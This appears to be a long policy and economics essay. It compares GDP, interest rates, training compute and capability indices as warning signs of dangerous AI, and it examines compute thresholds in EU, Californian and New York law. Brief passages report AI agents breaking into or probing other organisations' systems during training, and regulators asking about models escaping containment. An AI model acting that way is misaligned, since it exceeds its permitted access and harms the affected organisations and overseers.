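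Even if GDP is slow to react, investors might not be. Kokotajlo calls the market value of leading AI projects a "significantly better proxy" than world output. But share prices have a weakness of their own. In 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that they can reflect hopes for safe AI but not the risk from unsafe AI. They preferred real interest rates, which mainstream economic theory links to both growth and the risk of death:

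r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth, and σ describes how much people want to even out their consumption over time. The discount rate ρ includes the chance of dying. People save less if they expect to become much richer or die soon, which raises interest rates. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. A 10% yearly chance of extinction would add about 10 percentage points.

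Interest rates could therefore rise before either event, but an investor couldn't tell from them which one to expect. They might also stay low when they should rise. An investor who expects AI to soon transform the world gains little from betting on it, since the winnings would arrive when the investor was dead or already very rich. A point of no return that left people alive and prosperous for years might also have little effect on rates.

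### Whether the argument also counts against compute

Kokotajlo doesn't propose replacing GDP with training compute, and much of his argument applies to compute as well. Training compute can't indicate when either the growth or the danger will come, because a FLOP count doesn't show whether a model is better at persuasion or at running a factory, how long firms will take to adopt it, or how well people will defend themselves against it.

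Training compute still has the advantage that it is used before the model can pose any danger, whereas GDP growth could speed up before or after the danger. In Kokotajlo's comparison with the climate, compute is more like fuel use than temperature. Fuel use helps climate scientists forecast warming because they have estimated how much warming a given amount of carbon causes, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how much danger a given amount of compute creates.

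Training compute has risen before harmless advances as well as worrying ones, so an increase isn't a warning unless we know roughly how much compute the danger requires. Suppose researchers knew that some danger required between 1 and 1,000 times a certain amount of effective compute. If training compute grew fivefold a year and methods improved threefold a year, the largest runs would cross that range in about two and a half years. If compute grew only 1.65-fold a year, as the record did between Grok 3 and GPT-6 Astra, and methods improved at the same rate as before, crossing it would take a little over four years. Either window would be useful to a regulator, but nobody knows where the range begins.

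Compute's advantage also varies a lot between Kokotajlo's mechanisms:

| Route to danger | GDP | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| A system too expensive for most businesses | Changes little | Jumps before the system exists, if outsiders can see it |
| Capable AI that firms adopt slowly | Rises years later | Rises years earlier |
| AI that a government keeps secret | Changes little | Hidden, though chip purchases and power use may give it away |
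| Destructive use by a small group | Changes little | May be small, if a distilled model is enough |
| Persuasion with existing models | Changes little | Doesn't change |

Training compute would be most useful as an indicator in the scenario where a government takes over the country's computing centers, because the companies that lost access to their chips would notice even if the training run were secret. It would be least useful if people did the damage with existing models, because no new training run would precede the harm.

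Anyone worried about a particular route could test models for the skills it requires, but only once the models are at least partly trained. Before then, the planned size of a training run can help a developer or regulator decide which models to test, and have safeguards ready before the results come in.

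## Compute thresholds in law as a measure of risk

A law regulating AI models has to specify which models it covers. The Biden administration, and later lawmakers in the EU, California and New York, each set a threshold for the number of operations used in training and attached duties to models above it. An early draft of a Chinese AI law also listed training compute among the criteria for "critical AI", according to Heim and Koessler.

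| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10²³ | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of training data | In force |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
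| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶, plus revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### The European rules

Under EU law, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to meet this test. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model is safe enough to be exempt. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

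The legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, also empowers the Commission to change the threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in September, after that summer's amendments had taken effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

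Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million since August 2026, and that it can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* notes that models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B are both in that group.

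Someone who modifies another company's model may also legally become its provider. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, covered in Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), a company takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it can't find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead.

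For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could therefore use 10²⁵ FLOP to modify that model, enough to train a systemic-risk model from scratch, without becoming a provider. The rule keeps thousands of small companies that fine-tune models for their own use from becoming providers. But it measures the compute used for a modification, and some modifications that take little compute improve a model a great deal.

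### The American rules

President Biden's order of October 2023 set its main threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, above the training compute of every model then known. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, four weeks before xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed that threshold. The order's lower threshold for biological models had a more immediate effect, since one existing model was already estimated to meet it. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether this second threshold made sense. Specialized biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so many more organizations could reach a threshold set for them, and data quality matters more to their capabilities.

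California adopted the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a developer that modifies an existing model has to add its own compute to the original total. A small modification of a very large model could therefore produce a new "frontier model" under California's wording, while under the EU's rule it would not give the modifier a provider's duties.

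New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that applied to developers who had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Hochul and the legislature then agreed on amendments that brought the law closer to California's and replaced the spending test with a revenue test.

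### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds for the narrow purpose of identifying models that deserve a closer look. The thresholds are hard to evade, and outsiders can check whether a model meets them. A developer also knows how much compute it will use before training begins, so it can secure its computers against theft before the model exists.

Training cost also rises with compute, so a threshold exempts most universities and small firms without the regulator having to examine their finances. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run at about $7 million in 2024 and a 10²⁶ run at about $70 million, assuming a rental price they call optimistic. At $2 per H100-hour and 25 to 40% utilization, the smaller run would cost $14 million to $22 million. That is a lot for a university department but not for a well-funded startup, and the price keeps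 falling.

Other regulators also use crude filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency does a full ecological risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds some level. A false alarm wastes some laboratory time. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to work the same way. They call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and argue that it should generally not determine which safeguards a developer ultimately needs. A developer that takes precautions because of its model's compute should be able to drop them if tests show they were unnecessary.

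They expect false alarms, so a single harmless model above the threshold is weak evidence against their position. Dangerous models below the threshold are a more serious problem, because they may get no scrutiny at all.

### Hooker's case against the thresholds

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concludes that the thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. She objects mainly that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing as data and methods improve and as models use more inference compute. She adds that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at a given scale, so nobody can know where to set a threshold.

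Hooker also points out that none of the policies justified its threshold. Larger models do produce more toxic text and leak more of the private data they were trained on, but researchers found these effects in models trained with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The thresholds must therefore target dangers that nobody has yet observed, and she thinks governments should say which ones.

Some of Hooker's evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by their number of parameters rather than by compute. She notes that BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, loses to a model with 8 billion. But BLOOM trained on only about 366 billion tokens, using roughly 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama-3 8B used nearly twice as much compute because Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Hooker's other example is stronger. She reports that Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which used about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP,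 five times as much as Llama-3 8B.

The two sides agree that compute is a poor measure of risk, but disagree about how quickly the measure is getting worse. Heim and Koessler expected any change to be gradual, and doubted that improvements after pre-training would let a model skip several generations of scaling. They recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. Fine-tuning's share soon became much larger with reasoning models. The EU AI Act's approach is better on this point, since a recital includes fine-tuning and synthetic data in the total.

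Even that total leaves out inference compute. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, rejects a separate threshold for it. Several copies of a model can work on one problem in parallel, and one run can reuse the stored results of another, so it isn't clear what a regulator would add up. Osogami would instead limit how many steps an AI agent may take without human involvement, and raise the limit only as experience shows that slightly shorter sequences are safe. Such a limit addresses the danger he has in mind more directly, but a regulator couldn't apply it before the agent exists. He also concedes that there is currently no better way than training compute to evaluate models for existential risk.

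### One model on each side of the line

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A month later DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that anyone could download and that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1. The extra training was far too small to bring the total near the threshold, so the EU's presumption did not cover one of the strongest models in the world.

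Inflection-2 is an example of the opposite error. As of July 2024, it was the only model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Heim and Koessler. Inflection AI built it for Pi, a chatbot meant to be a friendly, supportive companion. Inflection-2 scored about 80% on MMLU, against about 88% for DeepSeek-V3, and there is no public sign that it posed a danger on the scale the law is meant to address.

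If the law had applied to both models, it would have presumed systemic risk from Inflection's but not from DeepSeek's, which was stronger. DeepSeek's model came out 13 months later, and if efficiency triples each year, it would have needed about a third of the compute to match Inflection's. The threshold failed here because of ordinary progress, without anyone trying to evade it.

Lowering the threshold to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cover DeepSeek-V3, but also Falcon 180B, which Hooker uses to show how little a large training run can achieve. The Commission's power to designate models individually handles such cases better, but it depends on officials noticing the model. In R1's case, the weights were already public by the time anyone outside DeepSeek could test it.

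The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP has a similar problem. GPT-4.5 was very probably above it, while the stronger GPT-5 was so close to it that outsiders can't tell whether it was above or below. A regulator could ask OpenAI, but the public has to rely on what the company says.

### How a fixed number ages

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP. It starts from the likely size of each year's largest training run and assumes that other models will be distributed below it roughly as in the past. Investment levels off in the conservative scenario and booms in the aggressive one.

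| By the start of | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | – | 10 | – |
| 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| 2028 | – | 80 | – |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

These figures are projections from May 2025. They leave out models that are not notable and count all versions built on one training run as a single model, so a regulator might have to deal with several times as many.

Raising the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP delays the first model to cross it by only about a year in the median scenario. By 2030, more than 100 models exceed the higher threshold. GPT-4 crossed the EU's threshold in March 2023, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had already listed 33 models above it. The median projection has 30 models above the American threshold a little less than two years after Grok 3.

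Whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold is less obvious, and depends on what it is meant to track. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was about half of GPT-4's training compute in March 2023. To stay at half of the largest run, it would have had to rise to roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the time of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. But if methods improved threefold a year, a developer could by then have matched the abilities of a 10²⁵ FLOP model from 2023 with about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. A threshold meant to follow the frontier would therefore now be more than 2,000 times higher than one meant to mark a fixed level of ability.

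The wording of the EU law supports raising the threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that "the most advanced" models must mean a group that changes over time, so the threshold should change with it. In 2024 they put the frontier at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, but since Astra it has been well above that range. Raising the threshold would let the EU's AI Office concentrate on fewer models. It would also end scrutiny of some models that are as capable as before, which is safe only if evaluators have learned that such models are not dangerous or society has become better at coping with them.

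Lowering the threshold to 10²³ FLOP would extend the EU's heavier duties to many developers who would struggle with them. In May 2025, Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more compute than that.

Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts each year to cover a fixed percentile of new models, ranked by an index of several measures instead of compute alone. Using a percentile would keep the regulator's workload manageable. But a percentile only compares models with one another, so the threshold would cover the top few even if all the new models that year were harmless, and would miss most of them if all were dangerous.

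### What compute, capability and risk thresholds are each for

Koessler and colleagues would use compute to decide which models to examine, capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, and risk estimates to decide where to set the capability thresholds.

To illustrate the last step with invented numbers, suppose 50 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The yearly chance of at least one success is then about 0.05%. A government decides that AI may add at most another 0.05 percentage points. If AI doesn't change the number of groups, it can at most double each group's chance without exceeding that limit. A model would reach the capability threshold if it doubled the success rate of similar people in a realistic trial, and it would then need safeguards strong enough to bring the added risk back down.

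Every number in this calculation is open to dispute, and a company has an incentive to choose low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. A compute threshold does not include that decision, so a reader of the AI Act cannot tell from "10²⁵" which harms the EU was willing to risk, or at what probability.

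European practice has moved some way toward this arrangement. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has signatories define tiers of systemic risk by capability. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, describes the code as the Commission's practical substitute for formal technical standards, which the Commission has not yet requested for these models. The AI Office has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which their models broke out of containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. In November 2026 the AI Act's scientific panel, which advises on enforcement, discussed evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The Commission's account of the meeting doesn't mention the compute threshold.

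### Users and revenue

Compute doesn't measure how many people depend on a model, so the AI Act lets the Commission consider the number of business and individual users as well. The Act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the single market. The EU similarly imposes stricter duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

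User numbers are a reasonable guide to some harms, such as those from bad medical advice, where the damage grows with the number of patients who ask the model. They are a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because one capable attacker is enough to cause the harm. They also can't trigger precautions before release. Heim and Koessler suggest using them alongside compute to catch the most widely used models.

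California and New York use a revenue threshold. In California, any developer that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP has some duties, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including affiliates' revenue, have to write and publish a safety framework. The revenue threshold protects small companies from the cost of compliance, and it reflects a company's ability to pay more than the capabilities of its models.

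A revenue test can miss an AI company that has plenty of money but hasn't earned any yet. Safe Superintelligence, a startup co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was valued at $32 billion in 2025 without having a product. A company like that could train a model far above the compute threshold and still escape the heavier duties. New York's original spending test would have covered it as soon as its training costs passed $100 million. Revenue is easier to check than training costs, though, because accountants already audit it, while a company has some freedom in how it divides its computing costs between training and other uses.

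The EU uses revenue to set fines, but not to classify models. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher, so it grows with revenue above €500 million.

None of these laws uses GDP, and it is hard to see how one could. A legal duty has to fall on someone, and GDP measures a whole economy. Even if growth doubled, a regulator couldn't tell from the national accounts whose model was responsible, and a company that wanted to stay under a GDP limit would have no way to do so. A firm can also become large enough to regulate without noticeably changing GDP, since California's $500 million threshold is less than 0.002% of US output.

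GDP would also trigger regulation too late. A law that required safety tests once growth reached 9% a year would apply only after firms had widely adopted the models it was supposed to test.

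## What compute, GDP and rival measures showed up to 2026

GDP growth stayed far below 9% in 2025 and 2026, both in the US and worldwide, while AI systems kept improving. The table lists yearly growth alongside the largest publicly known training run, leading scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the dates when developers announced that a model had reached, or might have reached, a dangerous level of capability.

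| Year | Largest known run (FLOP) | Frontier ECI score | US growth | World growth | Announcements of dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | – | −2% | −3% | – |
| 2021 | 9 × 10²³ (Megatron-Turing NLG) | – | 6% | 6.5% | – |
| 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ (PaLM) | – | 2.5% | 3.5% | – |
| 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ (Gemini Ultra) | 126 (GPT-4, March) | 3% | 3.5% | – |
| 2024 | 5 × 10²⁵ (Gemini Ultra) | 142 (o1, December) | 3% | 3.5% | – |
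| 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 150 (GPT-5, August) | 2.2% | 3.5% | Weapons: Anthropic (May) and OpenAI (July), both as a precaution |
| 2026 | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) until October, then about 10²⁷ (GPT-6 Astra) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September) | 2.3% (forecast) | 3.1% (forecast) | Cyber: OpenAI, "High" (February, as a precaution) and "Critical" (September) |

The ECI scores come from Epoch AI. The compute figures for the 2021 and 2022 runs are calculated using the formula 6 × N × D and the developers' published sizes. Growth figures before 2025 are rounded. The US figure for 2025 is the first estimate from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026). The world figure for 2025 and both forecasts for 2026 come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), as reported in The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026).

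### A compute record that stood still

Grok 4 held the training compute record on Epoch AI's list from July 2025 through September 2026, so the public record did not change for fourteen months. Between August 2025 and September 2026, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 150 to 167, nearly as large a gain as the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and GPT-5.

The record had gone unbroken for about as long once before, between Gemini Ultra in December 2023 and Grok 3 in early 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether a flat stretch means that nobody trained a larger model or that somebody did and didn't publish enough for an estimate. In 2026 somebody probably had, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a month before the October estimate of its training compute, which is about twice Grok 4's.

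Training compute for the most capable model rose roughly tenfold between GPT-5 and Astra, while the record for the largest training run only doubled. The two differed because GPT-5 led on capability in August 2025 with only about 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the total for Grok 4, the largest run at the time.

The slope that Ho and colleagues found in the Llama models shows roughly how much this matters. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on their scale and about 24 points apart on the published index, so one unit equals about 23 points. At that slope, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 points. Compute would explain fewer than 3 of the 17 points gained since GPT-5 judging by the record, but about 9 judging by the leading models. Both compute figures are rough and the Llama models are old, but the contrast doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

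This is a practical problem for the check proposed in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which is to see whether compute also jumped when capabilities suddenly improve faster. If capabilities had accelerated in the summer of 2026, OpenAI could have done this check properly at any time, but an outsider would have found no jump in compute in the public record and suspected that AI systems were speeding up AI research. The October estimate would then have made a jump in compute a much more likely explanation.

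### Declared thresholds and ordinary growth

Several leading developers define levels of dangerous capability in advance and announce when a model reaches one. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent in July. In February 2026, it treated the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk, the highest in the company's safety framework.

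On that day, the latest official figure for US growth was 1.5%, for the second quarter. (The US reports quarterly growth as an annual rate, as if the quarter's pace lasted all year.) The first figure for the third quarter, when OpenAI made its announcement, came out eight weeks later, on 29 October. It was 3.4%, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised it to 4.3% on 25 November.

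A rate of 4.3% is high for the US, and was the fastest in three years according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). But it is well within the country's historical range and less than half of Kokotajlo's 9%. It also covers only one quarter. The three quarters before it came in at 0.2%, 2.5% and 2.2%, so growth over the year was about 2.3%.

World growth is slowing while AI capability rises. The IMF expects growth to fall from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.1% in 2026, mainly because war in the Middle East has pushed up energy prices. An IMF official told Reuters that growth would have fallen to 2.5% without measures such as drawing down oil reserves. AI investment offset some of the war's effect. World growth is therefore a poor guide to AI progress over this period, because the change mostly reflects the war.

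A declared threshold is a developer's judgment about what a model could do, so it does not show that Astra was doing damage that economists missed. Evidence about actual harm in 2026 is mixed. Developers disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents broke into or probed other organizations' computer systems during training and testing, but Epoch AI's polls found no rise in cyber incidents among US adults.

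The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because a break-in at a company may never affect anyone who answers a poll. Polls are also bad at detecting small changes. If 10% of adults had a cyber incident in a typical year, and a pollster asked 1,000 people each time, a difference of less than about 2.6 points between two polls could easily be due to chance, so the true rate could rise by a quarter without a clear result. The polls are evidence against a large wave of AI-driven crime reaching ordinary people. But they can't rule out a growing chance of a rare, severe attack, and neither they nor the developers' disclosures can show how likely one is.

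### How AI spending enters GDP

AI did affect GDP in 2025 and 2026, but mostly through the money that companies spent on building it. Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up final spending:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

Here C is consumer spending, I is investment, G is government spending, X is exports and M is imports. If a company buys $100 million of servers, $70 million of which comes from abroad, investment rises by $100 million and imports by $70 million. GDP therefore rises by $30 million, the part produced in the US.

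The investment figure already includes the whole $100 million, so subtracting imports only removes the foreign part from US GDP and doesn't mean that imports reduce output.

A large share of the AI hardware used in the US is imported. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) report that American companies design most AI chips, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of them, and assembly is spread across Asia, the US and countries such as Mexico. The three Bank of Italy economists found that US investment in computers grew at annual rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025. In the first quarter, investment in information technology as a whole grew faster than at any time since IBM launched its personal computer in the 1980s. The effect on GDP was much smaller after they subtracted imports.

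The third quarter of 2026 followed the same pattern. Business spending on equipment grew at a rate of 21.8%. *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026), a Chinese financial report, puts the effect of trade on growth at −3.21 percentage points. Imports, not all of them AI hardware, made up about 2.6 points of that, and the remaining 0.6 came from a fall in exports. Unlike a rise in imports, a fall in exports means that foreigners bought less American output. Growth was 4.3%, so spending by American consumers, companies and governments added about 7.5 points.

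World GDP avoids this complication because one country's imports are another's exports, and the two cancel out. A server adds its full value to world output wherever its parts come from. The IMF's October forecasts reflect this, with upgrades for countries that supply AI hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand.

### AI's share of US growth

Economists disagree about how much of US growth came from AI, largely because they count different things. In an opinion piece for the bank ING, *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley (2026) compares several measures, including a well-known estimate by the Harvard economist Jason Furman.

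| What the estimate counts | Period | Share of US growth |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and software investment (Furman) | First half of 2025 | 92% |
| All information-processing equipment, software and data centers | Year to mid-2026 | 50% |
| Computers and software | Year to mid-2026 | 44% |
| Computers, software and data centers, minus net imports | Year to mid-2026 | 36% |

Knightley prefers the last measure and rounds it down to a third, since some of this spending is unrelated to AI. If AI also accounted for a third of the 2.3% growth over the year to September 2026, it added about 0.8 percentage points.

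Shares like these depend on how fast the rest of the economy grows. If technology investment adds 0.9 percentage points to growth, its share is 90% when the economy grows 1% and 23% when it grows 4%. Furman's figure is so high partly because the rest of the economy was weak in early 2025 and partly because it doesn't subtract imports.

The shares also don't show how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Other business investment fell year over year for six straight quarters up to early 2026, and Knightley thinks technology spending crowded it out. If so, some of the money companies spent on data centers would otherwise have gone into offices or factories, and AI's effect on growth was smaller than its share.

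Rising share prices also add to GDP, because people who feel richer spend more. Household financial assets have grown by $33 trillion since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Knightley guesses that people spend an extra 1.5 cents for each extra dollar of wealth, which comes to about $144 billion a year, or 0.44% of GDP. This is probably too high as an estimate of AI's effect, because it treats the entire increase in wealth as a result of AI.

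Households spend very little on AI by comparison. Bank data suggests that 2 to 3% of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month. With about 130 million households in the country, that is roughly $1 billion a year, or 0.003% of GDP.

Nearly all of AI's measurable contribution to GDP so far therefore comes from the start of the causal chain that runs from spending through chips, training and deployment to GDP. Building a data center raises GDP before anyone has trained a model in it, and by the same amount however capable that model turns out to be.

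This contribution can also disappear while AI keeps improving, because growth depends on the change in investment, not its level. In a $30 trillion economy, an increase in AI investment, net of imports, from $300 billion to $400 billion adds a third of a percentage point to growth. If investment stays at $400 billion the next year, it adds nothing, even though companies are still buying record amounts of hardware. The IMF already assumes in its forecasts that the AI boom will moderate, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

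### From investment to productivity

AI could contribute to GDP in two other ways as the data centers come into use, one of which is sales of AI services. Carpinelli and colleagues calculated in January 2026 that sales from new data centers could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment had up to then, if prices and utilization stayed the same. Subscriptions bought by households count as consumption, and those sold abroad count as exports. When an American company buys AI services to help make something else, GDP includes them only through the value of what that company sells.

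The other is productivity, meaning output per hour of work, which is the contribution that definitions of transformative AI refer to. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) looked for it in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note from July, by dividing industries into three groups by exposure to AI. Productivity seemed to grow faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information. But the trends in all three groups had been fairly steady, so the difference can't simply be credited to AI. If AI were raising productivity across the economy, the gap between the groups should widen.

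Experiments on individual tasks consistently find gains, but the note suggests that overall gains may be smaller because other steps in the work can become bottlenecks. If writing code takes a third of the time needed to ship a software product, and AI makes programmers 10% faster, the company can ship only about 3% more.

Some gains may also be missing from the statistics. In many services, statisticians infer output from revenue. If a translation agency uses AI to do twice as much work and halves its prices, its revenue stays the same, and statisticians can miss the extra work unless they account for the fall in price.

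Soto and colleagues conclude that the US was in a "buildout phase" in mid-2026, with no sign yet of broad worker displacement. They add that earlier general-purpose technologies, the kind that eventually change most industries, took years to raise measured productivity after investment began. One would therefore expect no clear signal in 2026 whether AI later transforms the economy or disappoints.

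### How much the figures change

GDP is an official statistic, but the first estimate for each quarter is unreliable. The successive estimates come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026), and the latest figures in the first two rows include revisions from that September's annual update.

| Quarter | First estimate | Second | Third | Latest by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
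| October–December 2025 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| January–March 2026 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| April–June 2026 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| July–September 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% | Due 23 December | 4.3% |

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) explains that the annual update reopened every quarter back to the start of 2021 to revision. The 0.2% figure comes from Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Business Standard's *US economy expands 3.4% in Q3 as consumer spending, AI investment rise* reports that economists' forecasts before the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 ranged from 1.0% to 4.2%. The revised figure is higher than all of those forecasts.

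The third-quarter revision also shows how much estimates of real investment depend on prices. Statisticians calculate real investment by dividing the money spent by a price index. If companies spend 10% more on software than before and software prices rise by 5%, real investment grows by about 4.8%. If statisticians later revise the price increase down to 2%, their estimate of real investment growth rises to about 7.8%, even though the spending figure hasn't changed.

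Something like this happened in November. *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (The Rio Times, 2026) attributes the higher investment figure mainly to revised software prices and says that the revision as a whole came "largely" from them. The second claim seems exaggerated. The Bureau of Economic Analysis also raised growth in current dollars, which is not adjusted for prices, from 5.6% to 6.2%, so lower prices can explain only about a third of the 0.9-point revision to real growth.

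One strong quarter of growth is also a poor guide to the next. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports that in late November, estimates based on early data put fourth-quarter growth at 2.9%. Growth could easily swing by a couple of points from one quarter to the next without any change in AI.

### Training compute and GDP on the five tests

An indicator of AI progress needs to have a stable relation to its target, provide enough lead time, be practical to measure, have a known danger level, and stay reliable when methods and incentives change.

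Training compute is related to capability, but the relation changes over time. Larger training runs produce better models when the methods are similar, and the tenfold increase in compute from GPT-5 to Astra probably explains a good part of the improvement. But GPT-5 had beaten GPT-4.5 with less compute. US GDP growth had no visible relation to capability. It was about 3% in 2023 and 2024 and a little over 2% in 2025 and 2026, while the best ECI score rose every year.

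Developers can use compute to anticipate progress well in advance, but it gave the public no advance notice in Astra's case. GDP includes both early and late signals. Investment in data centers comes before the models that will run in them, while productivity gains come after companies have adopted the models. Someone who sees only total GDP growth can't separate the two.

GDP is measured more accurately than compute, although its figures arrive late and are then revised. Annualized growth for the last quarter of 2025 was revised from 1.4% to 0.2%, for example, but that revision changes the level of GDP by only about 0.3%. Even Epoch AI's most reliable compute estimates can be off by a factor of three. A regulator with the power to demand records would be much better off using compute, because it could get a fairly exact figure for each model.

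Neither training compute nor GDP has a known level at which AI becomes dangerous. Astra does not establish 10²⁷ FLOP as that level for compute, because its cyber abilities depended on OpenAI's training methods as well as on the amount of compute. Another developer could use the same amount to train a translation or video model, and one with better methods could match Astra with less.

New methods can also make compute a less reliable indicator, as GPT-5 showed, though developers can't easily fake their compute. GDP is even harder to fake, but this advantage is limited because GDP responds to so many other things. In 2026, for example, an oil shock affected world growth more than any AI model did.

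### Compute stock

The compute stock covers the experiments and inference that the figure for one training run leaves out, and it gives earlier warning.

Government statistics offer a rough view of investment in AI infrastructure. Soto and colleagues treat data center construction as a leading indicator of demand for computing, because the shell is finished before the servers are installed. The shell is a small part of the cost, so Soto and colleagues also track investment in computers, although this includes ordinary office machines. Spending by the largest technology companies is another possible measure, but it includes projects unrelated to AI and omits data centers that the companies lease instead of building, so it could increasingly understate the total as leasing spreads.

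The same purchases therefore count toward both the compute stock and GDP, so a simultaneous rise may be only one piece of evidence.

The main weakness of using a stock of chips as an indicator is still that it doesn't show what the owners are doing with them. No particular stock size marks the point at which AI becomes dangerous, either. New methods also weaken the link between the stock and capability, though less than they weaken the link between a single training run's compute and capability, because finding new methods takes compute too.

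### Time horizons and the ECI

METR's time horizon and the ECI measure capability directly, so new training methods don't make them obsolete. Their weakness is that they can only be applied once a model exists, although the trend across earlier models can help predict the next one's capabilities.

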